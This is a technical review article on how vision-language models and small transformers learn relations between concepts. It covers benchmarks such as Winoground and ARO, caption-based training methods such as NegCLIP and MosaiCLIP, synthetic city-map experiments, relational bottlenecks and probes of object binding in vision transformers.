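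Images alone also contain some of the relations people use to judge similarity. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, can connect a fork with a plate. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) reports that in image-only models, the layers that better encode which objects appear together also tend to agree better with human judgements of object similarity.

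It is still unclear whether captions make the same difference to similarity in the largest models. Fan and colleagues didn't compare which images their CLIP and image-only encoders placed together. The growing match with language models suggests that the difference may shrink. But a large image-only model can still learn something from captions. When *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* trained one of the two largest DINOv3 models further on captioned images, the model got better at placing written synonyms near each other and grouping nouns by category. None of those images contained detectable text, so the model must have improved its representations of written words by learning from captions about the things those words name.

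## Training experiments: whether captions and scene graphs teach relations

Testing whether a network has learned the relations in its captions requires pictures or captions that differ only in the relation. Accuracy at naming birds or car models doesn't measure this.

### Same words, different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, as in "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". A model scores each caption against each photograph. The *group score* is the share of examples in which both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones.

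Random scores would rank the two correct pairings above the two incorrect ones one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible rankings do so. Crowdworkers scored 85.5%, the best model 14.5% and CLIP 8.0%. When the two photographs came from the same series, most models got every example wrong, which suggests that they scored one photograph higher whatever the caption. Ten of CLIP's 32 successes came from just 26 examples where the words change form, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", so a model could tell the captions apart without using word order.

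Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test, ARO, from Visual Genome's annotations. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, the model chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP gave the second caption a probability of 81%. ARO has 23,937 such choices, covering 48 relations. CLIP got 63% of them right, against 50% for guessing.

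ARO also tests whether models can tell a caption from four scrambled versions of it. CLIP chose the original 46% of the time for COCO captions and 59% for Flickr captions, well above the 20% expected from guessing. So even CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order, and calling it a "bag of words" model is an exaggeration.

High scores on ARO are harder to interpret than low ones, because anyone who knows English can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. Herzig and colleagues list results for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which connect an image encoder to a language model. Both picked the unscrambled caption at least 97% of the time, but their group scores on Winoground were 13.0% and 9.5%.

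In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) removed this shortcut by photographing the same objects in every arrangement. One set of four pictures shows a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. There are 205 such sets, and for each picture the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. People got all of them right. CLIP scored 31.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of the 18 models scored 47.8%.

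They also tried the arithmetic of king − man + woman on CLIP's representations of the photographs. If CLIP represented "on" consistently, then "mug on table" minus "mug under table" plus "bowl under table" should be closer to "bowl on table" than to the bowl's other three positions. It was in only 9% of tests, averaged over four versions of CLIP. That is worse than guessing, probably because the two mug photographs are so similar that adding their difference to "bowl under table" barely changes it. The same arithmetic with colours worked 61% of the time, so CLIP's representation of redness carries over from mugs to bowls much better than its representation of being on a table.

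### Later models do much better

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the table-and-chair half of the photographs. They also tested negation by asking models to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown".

| Model | Position (%) | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 28.4 |
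| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 46.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 64.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

In the negation test, three of the four attributes appear in the picture, and the correct answer is the one that doesn't. CLIP scores below chance because it tends to ignore "not" and choose an attribute that does appear.

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the best systems had already stopped failing on simple positions by then. Much stronger models have appeared since. These results don't show what fixed the problem, because the companies behind the top models haven't published their training data. CLIP is still more informative about what captions teach, because captions are its only supervision.

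*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) narrows CLIP's problem to how it matches images to text, rather than how it represents either one. If that is right, a low score on a matching test doesn't prove that the image encoder lost the relation. However, the failed arithmetic with mugs and bowls used only images, so matching can't be the whole problem for spatial relations.

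### What ignoring word order costs

A calculation with invented frequencies illustrates how little CLIP's loss rewards learning who is chasing whom. Suppose a model ignores word order, so it gives "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" the same score s for a photograph of the chase. Suppose it also scores every unrelated caption so low that the caption has almost no effect on the loss.

If the reversed caption isn't in the batch, the model finds the right caption with near certainty and its loss is about zero. If the reversed caption is there, the two split the probability equally, and the loss is

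$$-\log\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s}} = \log 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

If one example in a thousand includes a reversed caption, ignoring word order increases the average loss by 0.0007 nats. Adding a reversed caption for every image makes the increase 0.69 nats, a thousand times as large.

One in a thousand is probably too high, since Kamath, Hessel and Chang point out that two captions in a batch will almost never differ only in a preposition. They contrast this with dog breeds, because a batch of 32,000 contains many dogs. If 30 captions in a batch differed only in the breed, a model that couldn't tell breeds apart would incur a loss of log 30, or about 3.4 nats, on each of them.

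Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much word order matters by shuffling captions in a retrieval task, which is essentially what CLIP is trained to do. Given a photograph, the model searches the captions of 5,000 COCO images for one written for that photograph. The table gives the share of photographs for which the model's top choice was correct.

| Model | Original captions | All words shuffled |
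|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 34% |
| BLIP | 81% | 69% |
| X-VLM | 79% | 63% |

They describe the losses as marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct answers. But CLIP still found the right caption among thousands 34% of the time with all the words shuffled, which is remarkable. Some of the drop may come from giving CLIP shuffled text unlike anything in its training. When they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, which leaves the grammar mostly intact but changes who did what, CLIP was right 42% of the time.

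### What people leave out of captions

The other obstacle is that people seldom write down relations that anyone can see. Kamath and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include saying no more than the listener needs. Someone captioning a picture of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the arrangement matters. Researchers in natural language processing call this gap between the world and what people write about it *reporting bias*.

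The researchers searched LAION-2B, the web collection behind OpenCLIP, for spatial phrases such as "right of", then checked 100 of the matches by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". They estimate that only 0.1% of captions state a spatial relation visible in the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

More data of the same kind doesn't improve spatial accuracy, because people keep writing captions the same way. Across 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose steeply with more computation, but spatial accuracy didn't improve. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

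Rarity may not be the whole problem, since 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. Kamath, Hessel and Chang made spatial language common by training CLIP further on four million LAION pairs that all contained a preposition, but its score on their photographs only rose from 31.0% to 33.1%. They suggest this was because the loss still didn't require CLIP to use the prepositions, and because many of the prepositions were ambiguous. For instance, "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture.

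How often a word appears in training captions seems to matter somewhat. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION's captions, about four times as often as all the tested prepositions combined. Two OpenCLIP models chose correctly 52% of the time with captions of the form "a mug behind a bowl" and 67% of the time with captions of the form "a bowl with a mug in the background". Guessing gives 50%. The models had learned something about depth, but only in connection with the word people use in photo captions.

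Reporting bias is also easy to reduce when the captions are being written. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions, then counted the captions that correctly expressed each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
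| PixMo's | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Written to ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions call for counts and positions, and the resulting data contains mostly those. People supply the kind of information they are asked for, and asking for one kind does little to elicit other kinds.

The researchers checked whether such captions would teach relations only in the case of counting, by training LLaVA-1.5 13B further on 26,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% when 6.9% did. A comparison between models also suggests that performance depends on more than how often relations appear in the training text. An estimated 4.7% of LLaVA-1.5's training text states a spatial relation, compared with 2.2% of Molmo's, but Molmo is far better at tasks involving positions. Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which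 these estimates don't include.

### Adding reversed captions to the batch

If the loss rarely requires word order, the obvious remedy is to train on examples that make it necessary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding an altered copy of every caption to each batch. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". They also added similar-looking photographs to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relations, up from 63%, and 86% on unscrambling COCO captions, up from 46%.

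It was the altered captions and similar photographs that did this, and not the extra training on good captions. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Graph Space*, include the comparison that shows it, using about 100,000 examples from each of three sources. The scores are for ARO's relations. (They measured 59.8% for the original CLIP, slightly below the earlier 63%.)

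| Further training of CLIP | COCO | Conceptual 12M | Flickr (YFCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Plain captions | 58.9 | 58.1 | 51.4 |
| NegCLIP's method | 81.7 | 71.5 | 57.8 |
| Scene graphs parsed from the captions | 82.6 | 80.4 | 74.3 |

Training on plain captions didn't improve the score, even when the captions came from COCO. NegCLIP's method raised the score by 22 points with COCO captions but lowered it by 2 with Flickr text, which is often too messy for swapping words to produce a useful alternative.

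NegCLIP's advantage over CLIP nearly disappears on tests that are less like its training. Herzig and colleagues report that both models have a Winoground group score of 8.0%. On the photographs of mugs and tables, NegCLIP scored 34.4% and CLIP scored 31.0%.

A shortcut may explain the difference. An altered caption never belongs to any picture in the batch, so the model can lower its loss by learning to recognize altered captions without checking them against the picture. This shortcut would help on ARO, where the wrong caption is also altered and often absurd, but not on Winoground or the photographs of household objects, where every caption is true of some picture.

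Kamath, Hessel and Chang tried a stricter version on their four million pairs, replacing each preposition with its opposite. "Above" and "below" both occur in sensible captions, which leaves less room for shortcuts. CLIP couldn't fit the data. Its loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the altered captions, and larger versions did no better. The researchers conclude that the model could narrow the choice to the two captions but couldn't learn which was right. But a model that split its probability evenly between the two would have a loss of only 0.69, so something else must also have gone wrong, such as confident mistakes or unstable training.

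Captions that only stated positions, generated automatically from COCO and a similar dataset, worked better. After training on 300,000 examples, half of them ordinary COCO captions, CLIP improved by an average of 14.6 points on new pictures from those two sources. On the photographs of household objects, it got 4.3 points worse. The relations were largely the same, but the pictures looked different and showed objects in unusual places. An abstraction like "left of" should apply despite those differences, so CLIP had probably learned something closer to where particular objects tend to be.

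### Scene graphs parsed from captions

The bottom row of the table comes from MosaiCLIP, a method by Singh and colleagues. It parses each caption into a scene graph and divides the graph into small pieces with one or two objects each. A template turns each piece into a short text, such as "dog chasing cat", and the model learns to match the photograph to several of these texts at once. It also learns to reject pieces in which an object, attribute or relation has been swapped or replaced.

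The graphs contain only information about the photograph that is already in the caption, so any gain comes from how the training uses the caption. Training with graphs improves accuracy on relations over NegCLIP by 16.5 points with Flickr text, 8.9 with Conceptual 12M and 0.9 with COCO, whose captions are clean. The graphs therefore seem to help mainly by extracting the usable parts of messy text.

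Singh and colleagues also removed kinds of altered text one at a time. Without the kinds aimed at relations, accuracy on ARO's relations fell by only one or two points. They then kept only the text that gave a single object a wrong attribute, such as a blue dog in place of a brown one. The COCO model still scored 79.0% on relations, 20 points more than with plain captions. Learning to reject wrong attributes seems unlikely to teach a network relations such as who is chasing whom, so this result fits the suspicion that models can score well on ARO partly by spotting altered text.

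Most of the improvement also seems to come from the text encoder. MosaiCLIP beat NegCLIP by 3.7 points on ARO's relation test when the researchers trained only the text encoder, but the two methods did equally well when they trained only the image encoder. The graphs' advantage on this test is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents pictures.

The CREPE benchmark tests separately whether the gains extend to combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training and to concepts that never occurred at all.

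| Further training on Conceptual 12M | New combinations | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Plain captions | 45.8 | 35.6 |
| NegCLIP's method | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| MosaiCLIP | 72.4 | 40.9 |
| Guessing | 14.3 | 20.0 |

The gain over NegCLIP is up to 18 points for new combinations, according to the abstract, but only 3.4 points for new concepts. A network that has learned "chasing" from dogs and cats may therefore get better at recognising a goose chasing a child, but training on "chasing" does little for a relation the network has never encountered.

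The results are weakest for verbs. Singh and colleagues report consistent improvement on SVO-Probes, which tests whether models can distinguish pictures that differ in the subject, verb or object, but this describes the average over all three. In the runs with separate scores, accuracy on verbs was 83.9% after training on plain captions, 84.0% with NegCLIP's method and 83.4% with MosaiCLIP. Only accuracy on subjects and objects improved.

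### Scene graphs drawn by people

Visual Genome's graphs do add information, because people made them by looking at the pictures. Herzig and colleagues used them to train existing models further, along with a small sample of ordinary web captions. They turned each graph into text and created false captions by editing the graph, for example by reversing "dog chasing cat". They also gave the image encoder extra units and trained these to predict the objects and relations in the graph, with their locations. That last step matters here because it requires the image encoder itself to represent relations. Adding the parts one by one to BLIP gave these results:

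| Version of BLIP | Winoground group score |
|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 |
| Further training on Visual Genome's written descriptions | 16.0 |
| Text generated from the graphs | 16.5 |
| The same, plus false captions | 19.0 |
| The same, plus predicting the graph from the image | 21.5 |
| Full method, with all relations deleted from the graphs | 15.8 |

More text about the same pictures barely helped, and graph text was hardly better than ordinary descriptions. The false captions and the prediction task each added 2.5 points. Deleting the relations removed almost the entire gain, although the graphs still listed every object and attribute. This is the best evidence among these experiments that stating relations helps in a way that listing objects can't. It doesn't show how relations help, because deleting them changes the text, the false captions and the prediction task together.

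Winoground has only 400 examples, though, so 2.5 points is 10 examples, and the effect of deleting the relations is 23 examples. The same method raised CLIP's group score only from 8.0% to 9.8%. On another benchmark, VL-Checklist, BLIP improved from 75.2% to 81.8% on attributes but only from 81.5% to 81.9% on relations. Herzig and colleagues left out the part of that benchmark that comes from Visual Genome, so the gain on relations may not have carried over to other pictures.

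### Relations as the thing to predict

Ordinary captions can also teach relations if the network is trained to predict them. In *Learning to Generate Scene Graph from Natural Language Supervision*, Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2021) parsed captions into triples such as (man, drive, boat). An existing object detector found the man and the boat in the picture, and the network learned to predict the word that relates them, "drive". Every triple contributes to this loss, regardless of what else is in the batch.

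The network learned to produce whole scene graphs for new pictures. On Visual Genome, it did 30% better, in relative terms, than an earlier method trained on human-annotated graphs without object locations. The relations in ordinary captions are evidently good enough to learn from, but CLIP's training doesn't require it to use them. Results from X-VLM also suggest this. X-VLM learns to match phrases to marked regions of a picture as well as whole captions to whole pictures, and it did best among the models that Kamath, Hessel and Chang tested without task-specific training.

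But part of this score may come from guessing the relation from the names of the two objects, which Zhong and colleagues give their network as text. For a man and a boat, "drive" is a reasonable guess even without the picture. Testing the network on photographs of the same two objects in every arrangement would show how much it gets from the picture.

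## Synthetic worlds: changing the relations while the world stays fixed

Experiments with photographs can't fully separate relations from everything else in the training data. Even deleting the relations from Visual Genome's graphs changed several things at once. In a synthetic world, researchers choose the facts, so they know exactly what structure a network could learn. They can keep that structure fixed and vary only which questions about it the training data cover.

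### Seven ways to describe one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The network is a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it never receives the coordinates. Each city has a random number as its name, and the training data consist of lines like this:

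`dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`

Here, cities 865 and 4879 are 769 units apart on a flat map, where a unit is a tenth of a degree. The network learns to predict each line one character at a time. The distance between two cities never changes, so these lines directly give the relations between concepts, which captions rarely do.

Park generated a million lines for each of seven tasks and trained a separate network on each task. The last column describes how the cities' representations look along their main directions of variation.

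| Task | Sample line | Shape of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | `dist(c_865,c_4879)=769` | Threads |
| Perimeter | `perimeter(c_4567,c_8901,...)=2856` | A sheet |
| Angle | `angle(c_2345,c_6789,c_123)=97` | A sheet |
| Triangle area | `triarea(c_1234,c_5678,c_9012)=45823` | Arcs |
| Compass direction | `compass(c_1234,c_5678)=NE` | Separate clusters |
| Inside | `inside(c_9012;c_3456,...)=FALSE` | A diffuse cloud |
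| Crossing | `cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_123,c_4567)=TRUE` | None, because training failed |

For "inside", the network predicts whether the first city lies within the outline formed by the others. For "crossing", it predicts whether the line joining two cities crosses the line joining two others.

The shapes differed a lot, even though all the networks had learned about the same cities. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates for every task except crossing, but more cleanly for some tasks than others. Someone who used only the probe would conclude that the networks had learned much the same thing.

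The geometry of a network's representations seems to depend on what the network has to compute as well as on the facts in its data. The amount of information in the data doesn't explain the differences. A full set of distances determines the map except for its position, rotation and whether it is mirrored, and so does a full set of perimeters. Answers about which cities lie inside an outline determine less, because they stay the same if someone stretches the whole map in one direction. Yet distance produced the most unusual representations of the six tasks the networks learned, as measured by CKA, which ignores rotation and mirroring, while the perimeter network formed a sheet like the angle network's.

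### More tasks, more similar representations

Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once. The CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, while every pair of two-task networks scored above 0.84. This included pairs with no task in common, such as one network trained on angles and compass directions and another on perimeters and insides. For such pairs, CKA averaged about 0.85 in the last three of the network's six layers, and adding a third task didn't raise it.

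The coordinates were already readable from single-task networks. Because CKA is biased toward high-variance directions, the increase probably reflects the map becoming more prominent with additional tasks. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation show a recognisable world map without any probe.

This result supports the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, which holds that networks should become more alike as they learn more tasks, because fewer representations are good enough for all of them. It is one proposed explanation for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different data and modalities converge on one representation of the world.

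Park describes the support as partial, because all the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text. Every task was also a function of the same two coordinates, so the networks had an obvious representation to converge on. Networks trained on more tasks also trained on more facts. Each network processed 42 million lines in total, but these included only one million different lines for a single-task network, compared with three million for a three-task network. Training a single-task network on three million different lines would help separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more facts.

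Combining tasks also helped the network learn crossing, which it never learned alone but did learn when trained with any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task gives the network a map it can use for crossing. A true-or-false answer about four cities is probably little help to a network that hasn't learned where any of them are. Some relations may therefore be impossible to learn in practice from data about those relations alone, even if the data contain enough information.

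### Bare labels can work if there are enough of them

Training on labels can have a similar effect if the labels cover enough different classifications. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, described each input by five hidden variables. In their example, the input is a berry, and two of the variables could be its colour and shape. They scrambled the variables into a code with close to 200 dimensions, then trained a network to make several yes-or-no classifications from it. Each classification depended on whether a randomly weighted sum of the hidden variables exceeded a threshold.

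With one classification, the representation collapsed to a single dimension, because the network could discard everything that didn't affect the answer. With two, it was mostly a flat plane. With at least as many classifications as hidden variables, the network recovered all five variables in a form that Johnston and Fusi call abstract. In this form, changing red to blue moves the representation by about the same amount whatever the berry's shape, much as changing gender does in the king and queen example.

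They tested this by training a linear classifier on half of the possible inputs and applying it to the other half. For example, a classifier that learned to separate red from blue on round berries should also work on long ones. The classifier failed on the scrambled code but succeeded on the trained network's representation. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports the same effect in recurrent networks and transformers, where performance on untrained regions improved with the number of tasks.

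So a network can learn well-organised concepts from training data that don't state relations. Ten independent yes-or-no labels per input can be enough, whereas one label from a long list may leave out most of the variables. But the labels in this experiment were unusually helpful because most of them were simple functions of the hidden variables, and real labels may not be that simple.

### Adding a hundred cities later

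The networks in these experiments learned all their concepts together. To see what happens when a network learns new concepts later, Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and taught them to the network that had already learned all seven tasks. The new cities don't change any existing answer. If the network uses one map for all seven tasks, learning where the new cities are from one task should let it answer questions about them in the other six.

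Park trained the network further on 100,000 lines from a single task, each mentioning at least one new city, along with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. The result depended heavily on the task. Training on angles improved the network on all the other tasks for the new cities, but after training on distances, it could answer only distance questions about them.

Combining distance with a second task made results worse. For example, if training on angles alone closes 80% of the gap between new and old cities on compass questions, and training on distances alone closes 10%, then training on both should close at least about 80%, since the two sets of lines are consistent. Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks, and every pair that fell clearly short of this standard included distance.

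Probes suggest that this happened because the network stored the new cities outside the shared map, where the other tasks couldn't use them. Park fitted a linear probe to the old cities and used it to locate the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training had included distances as when it hadn't. A network that had the new cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean wasn't the cause. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance.

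Park calls a task *divergent* if a network trained on it alone has low CKA with networks trained on other tasks, and proposes divergence as a warning sign for late learning. Across pairs of tasks, higher CKA correlated only loosely with better transfer to the new cities. Distance was the only divergent task, so the claim that divergent tasks in general do harm rests on one example.

The failure shows that a network can have a well-organised representation and still fail to integrate new concepts into it. If large models behave similarly, a model taught about a new drug through only one kind of question could answer that kind correctly but fail to connect the drug with anything else it has learned.

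### Relations that appear only in the prompt

A language model can also meet new relations in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, a long list of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour. As the list grew, the model's representations of the words rearranged themselves into the grid. They measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*,

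$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average representation of word i. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

The prompt's relations didn't always replace the old ones. In one test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a late one, as the prompt's ring required. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions of variation still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still followed the scrambled order well once the prompt was long enough, so the most prominent geometry was a poor guide to the model's behavior.

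Copying could explain some of this behaviour, because the prompt contains many examples of which word follows which. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two graphs and found both graphs in the model's representations at once, in perpendicular directions. Transplanting late-layer activations from one prompt to another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies local transitions in parallel. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicates the rearrangement in newer models but finds that they have trouble using the new representations.

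### Memorising a graph one edge at a time

Each line about a distance or an angle carries some information about the whole map. A line saying that two points are neighbours carries much less, but networks can build an overall geometry from such lines too. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central point. They trained a transformer on every pair of neighbours, in both directions. They also gave it the endpoints of some paths and trained it to produce the route from the centre to each one.

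The first step is the hard part, because the network has to choose among all the paths that leave the centre. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, it chose this step correctly for paths it hadn't practised, with up to 100% accuracy. It succeeded even when the researchers trained it only on the first step of each practice route. If the network stored only a table of neighbours, it would have to work backwards from the endpoint through as many as ten lookups before producing anything, which should be extremely hard to learn without help at each step.

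It could do this because the points on each path had similar representations. A small example shows how neighbours alone can produce this arrangement. Take a centre with two paths of three points each, a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃. Let L be the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbours. Its smoothest eigenvector, apart from the constant one, gives the points these values:

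| a₃ | a₂ | a₁ | Centre | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

The endpoint a₃ and the first step a₁ are never listed as neighbours, but the product of their values is 0.42, while the product for a₃ and b₁ is −0.42. The network can therefore find the first step towards a₃ with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose value has the largest product with that of a₃.

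The same kind of eigenvector puts the months in a circle, though a shortage of dimensions contributed to that result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a geometry formed without such a shortage, and also when they trained only on neighbours and not on finding routes. A lookup table would have fitted the data equally well. For graphs like these, the table was about as compact as the geometry, and in small graphs it formed in about two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry. They leave open why networks learn the geometry instead. A simpler two-layer model learned a cleaner version of it, and they suspect that transformers mix the geometry with some direct lookup.

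For concept relations, then, the structure that the stated facts imply together matters, as well as what each fact states. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that when a network stores facts in a shared geometry, they may be harder to edit or delete one at a time.

### Building relations into the architecture

So far, the data have supplied the relations, but an architecture can also force a network to use them. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a *relational bottleneck* as any mechanism that lets only relations between inputs reach the part of the network that does the reasoning. Given dog, cat, dog, that part receives only the scene relations, namely that the first and third items match and the second differs, and nothing about dogs or cats. It would receive the same information for plane, car, plane,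 so a rule learned from one sequence applies to the other.

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) tested an early version, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. One part of the network encodes each picture, and a separate controller writes its own label next to each encoding in a memory. When a new picture arrives, the network compares its encoding with those in memory and gives the controller the labels of the closest matches. The controller never receives the encodings, so it can learn only from which pictures match.

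The pictures were 100 written characters. In the hardest versions of the tests, the network trained on only a few of them and was tested on the rest. One task was to decide whether two characters were the same. Another was to recognise a pattern such as ABA in one row and complete a second row with the same pattern. The network got at least 95% right on all four tasks, even though training for the same-or-different task used just two characters, which allowed only four problems. Some rival architectures, including a transformer, did well when training included more characters, but none succeeded in the hardest versions.

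A bottleneck in a network's architecture can also change how it organises ordinary properties, even when the training data are the same. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained two networks on the same pairs of shapes, which varied in size and brightness, to judge their similarity. The bottleneck forced one network to base its answer on the distance between its representations of the two shapes, while the other could combine them freely. Only the first learned to represent size and brightness along perpendicular directions. It also learned faster, including on sizes and brightnesses outside the training range.

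More varied data can make up for the lack of a bottleneck. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns made of arbitrary tokens. To check whether a network represented the rule separately from the tokens, they took the average difference between its activations for the two rules and added it to its activations for a new example. The *flip rate* is how often this changed the network's answer to the one the other rule would give.

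| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Any token can be A or B | 98% |
| Each token is always A or always B | Near 0% |

The last row resembles a set of captions in which dogs always do the chasing. The network can get nearly everything right by learning which tokens play which role, without learning the rule. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, networks trained this way failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed with 10,000, presumably because learning the rule was then easier than memorising so many roles. Very long training also raised the flip rate for small vocabularies.

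Architecture mattered little once the data were varied enough. A plain network with no attention mechanism reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. A relational bottleneck therefore seems most useful when data are scarce or repetitive.

### From small networks to large models

Large language models train on huge amounts of varied text, so a built-in bottleneck may add little to them. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier transformer that, with relational attention added, learned purely relational tasks from far less data than usual. On web text, relational attention lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, only from 16.94 to 16.09 in a model with 350 million parameters, and the gain was smaller in larger models.

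Large models can also solve the same task differently. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identified three groups of attention heads in Llama3-70B. The earliest heads turn words into variables such as A and B, later heads predict the next variable in the pattern, and the last heads retrieve the word that variable stands for. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained developed heads like the earliest group but applied the rule differently. Li and Webb suspect that the later heads require more varied rules, but they haven't tested this yet.

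Applying the city results to a large model is harder still. Park knew how many tasks there were, gave each the same number of lines and made every answer correct. Web text has no list of tasks, its statements are often wrong or incomplete, and some relations appear far more often than others. Experiments in a small world can show that the choice of questions is enough to change a network's representations, but not which kinds of text would act like the distance task when a large model learns something new.

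## Probing trained models for objects, categories and relations

Researchers can probe trained models for objects, categories and relations, and compare models that learned from labels, captions, text or images alone. These models differ in much more than the kind of data, so any difference between them has several possible causes. Researchers can't isolate the cause by retraining the largest models with one thing changed, as they can in experiments with synthetic worlds.

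### Which patches belong to the same object

To represent a dog chasing a cat, a network must track which legs and ears belong to which animal. Psychologists call this *object binding*. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for it in vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute a vector for each. They trained probes to predict whether two patches lie on the same object.

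A linear probe does badly at this, and a small example shows why. Suppose every patch on the dog has the value +1 and every patch on the cat has −1. Adding two patches gives 2 for dog–dog, −2 for cat–cat and 0 for dog–cat, so no single threshold separates the same-animal pairs from the mixed ones. Multiplying them works, because the product is +1 for both same-animal pairs and −1 for the mixed pair. The best probe extends this product to whole vectors:

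$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here x and y are the two patches' representations, W is a learned symmetric matrix, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which every object is outlined. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer.

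| Model | Trained on | Accuracy (%) | Gain over 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images alone | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Images alone | 88.8 | 16.2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | Captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| Masked autoencoder (ViT-L) | Images alone | 76.3 | 3.7 |

The best model was trained without labels or captions, so a network doesn't need either to learn this relation. The masked autoencoder was also trained on images alone but did worse, so the objective matters too. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns about objects because its loss rewards features that stay the same across different views of one scene.

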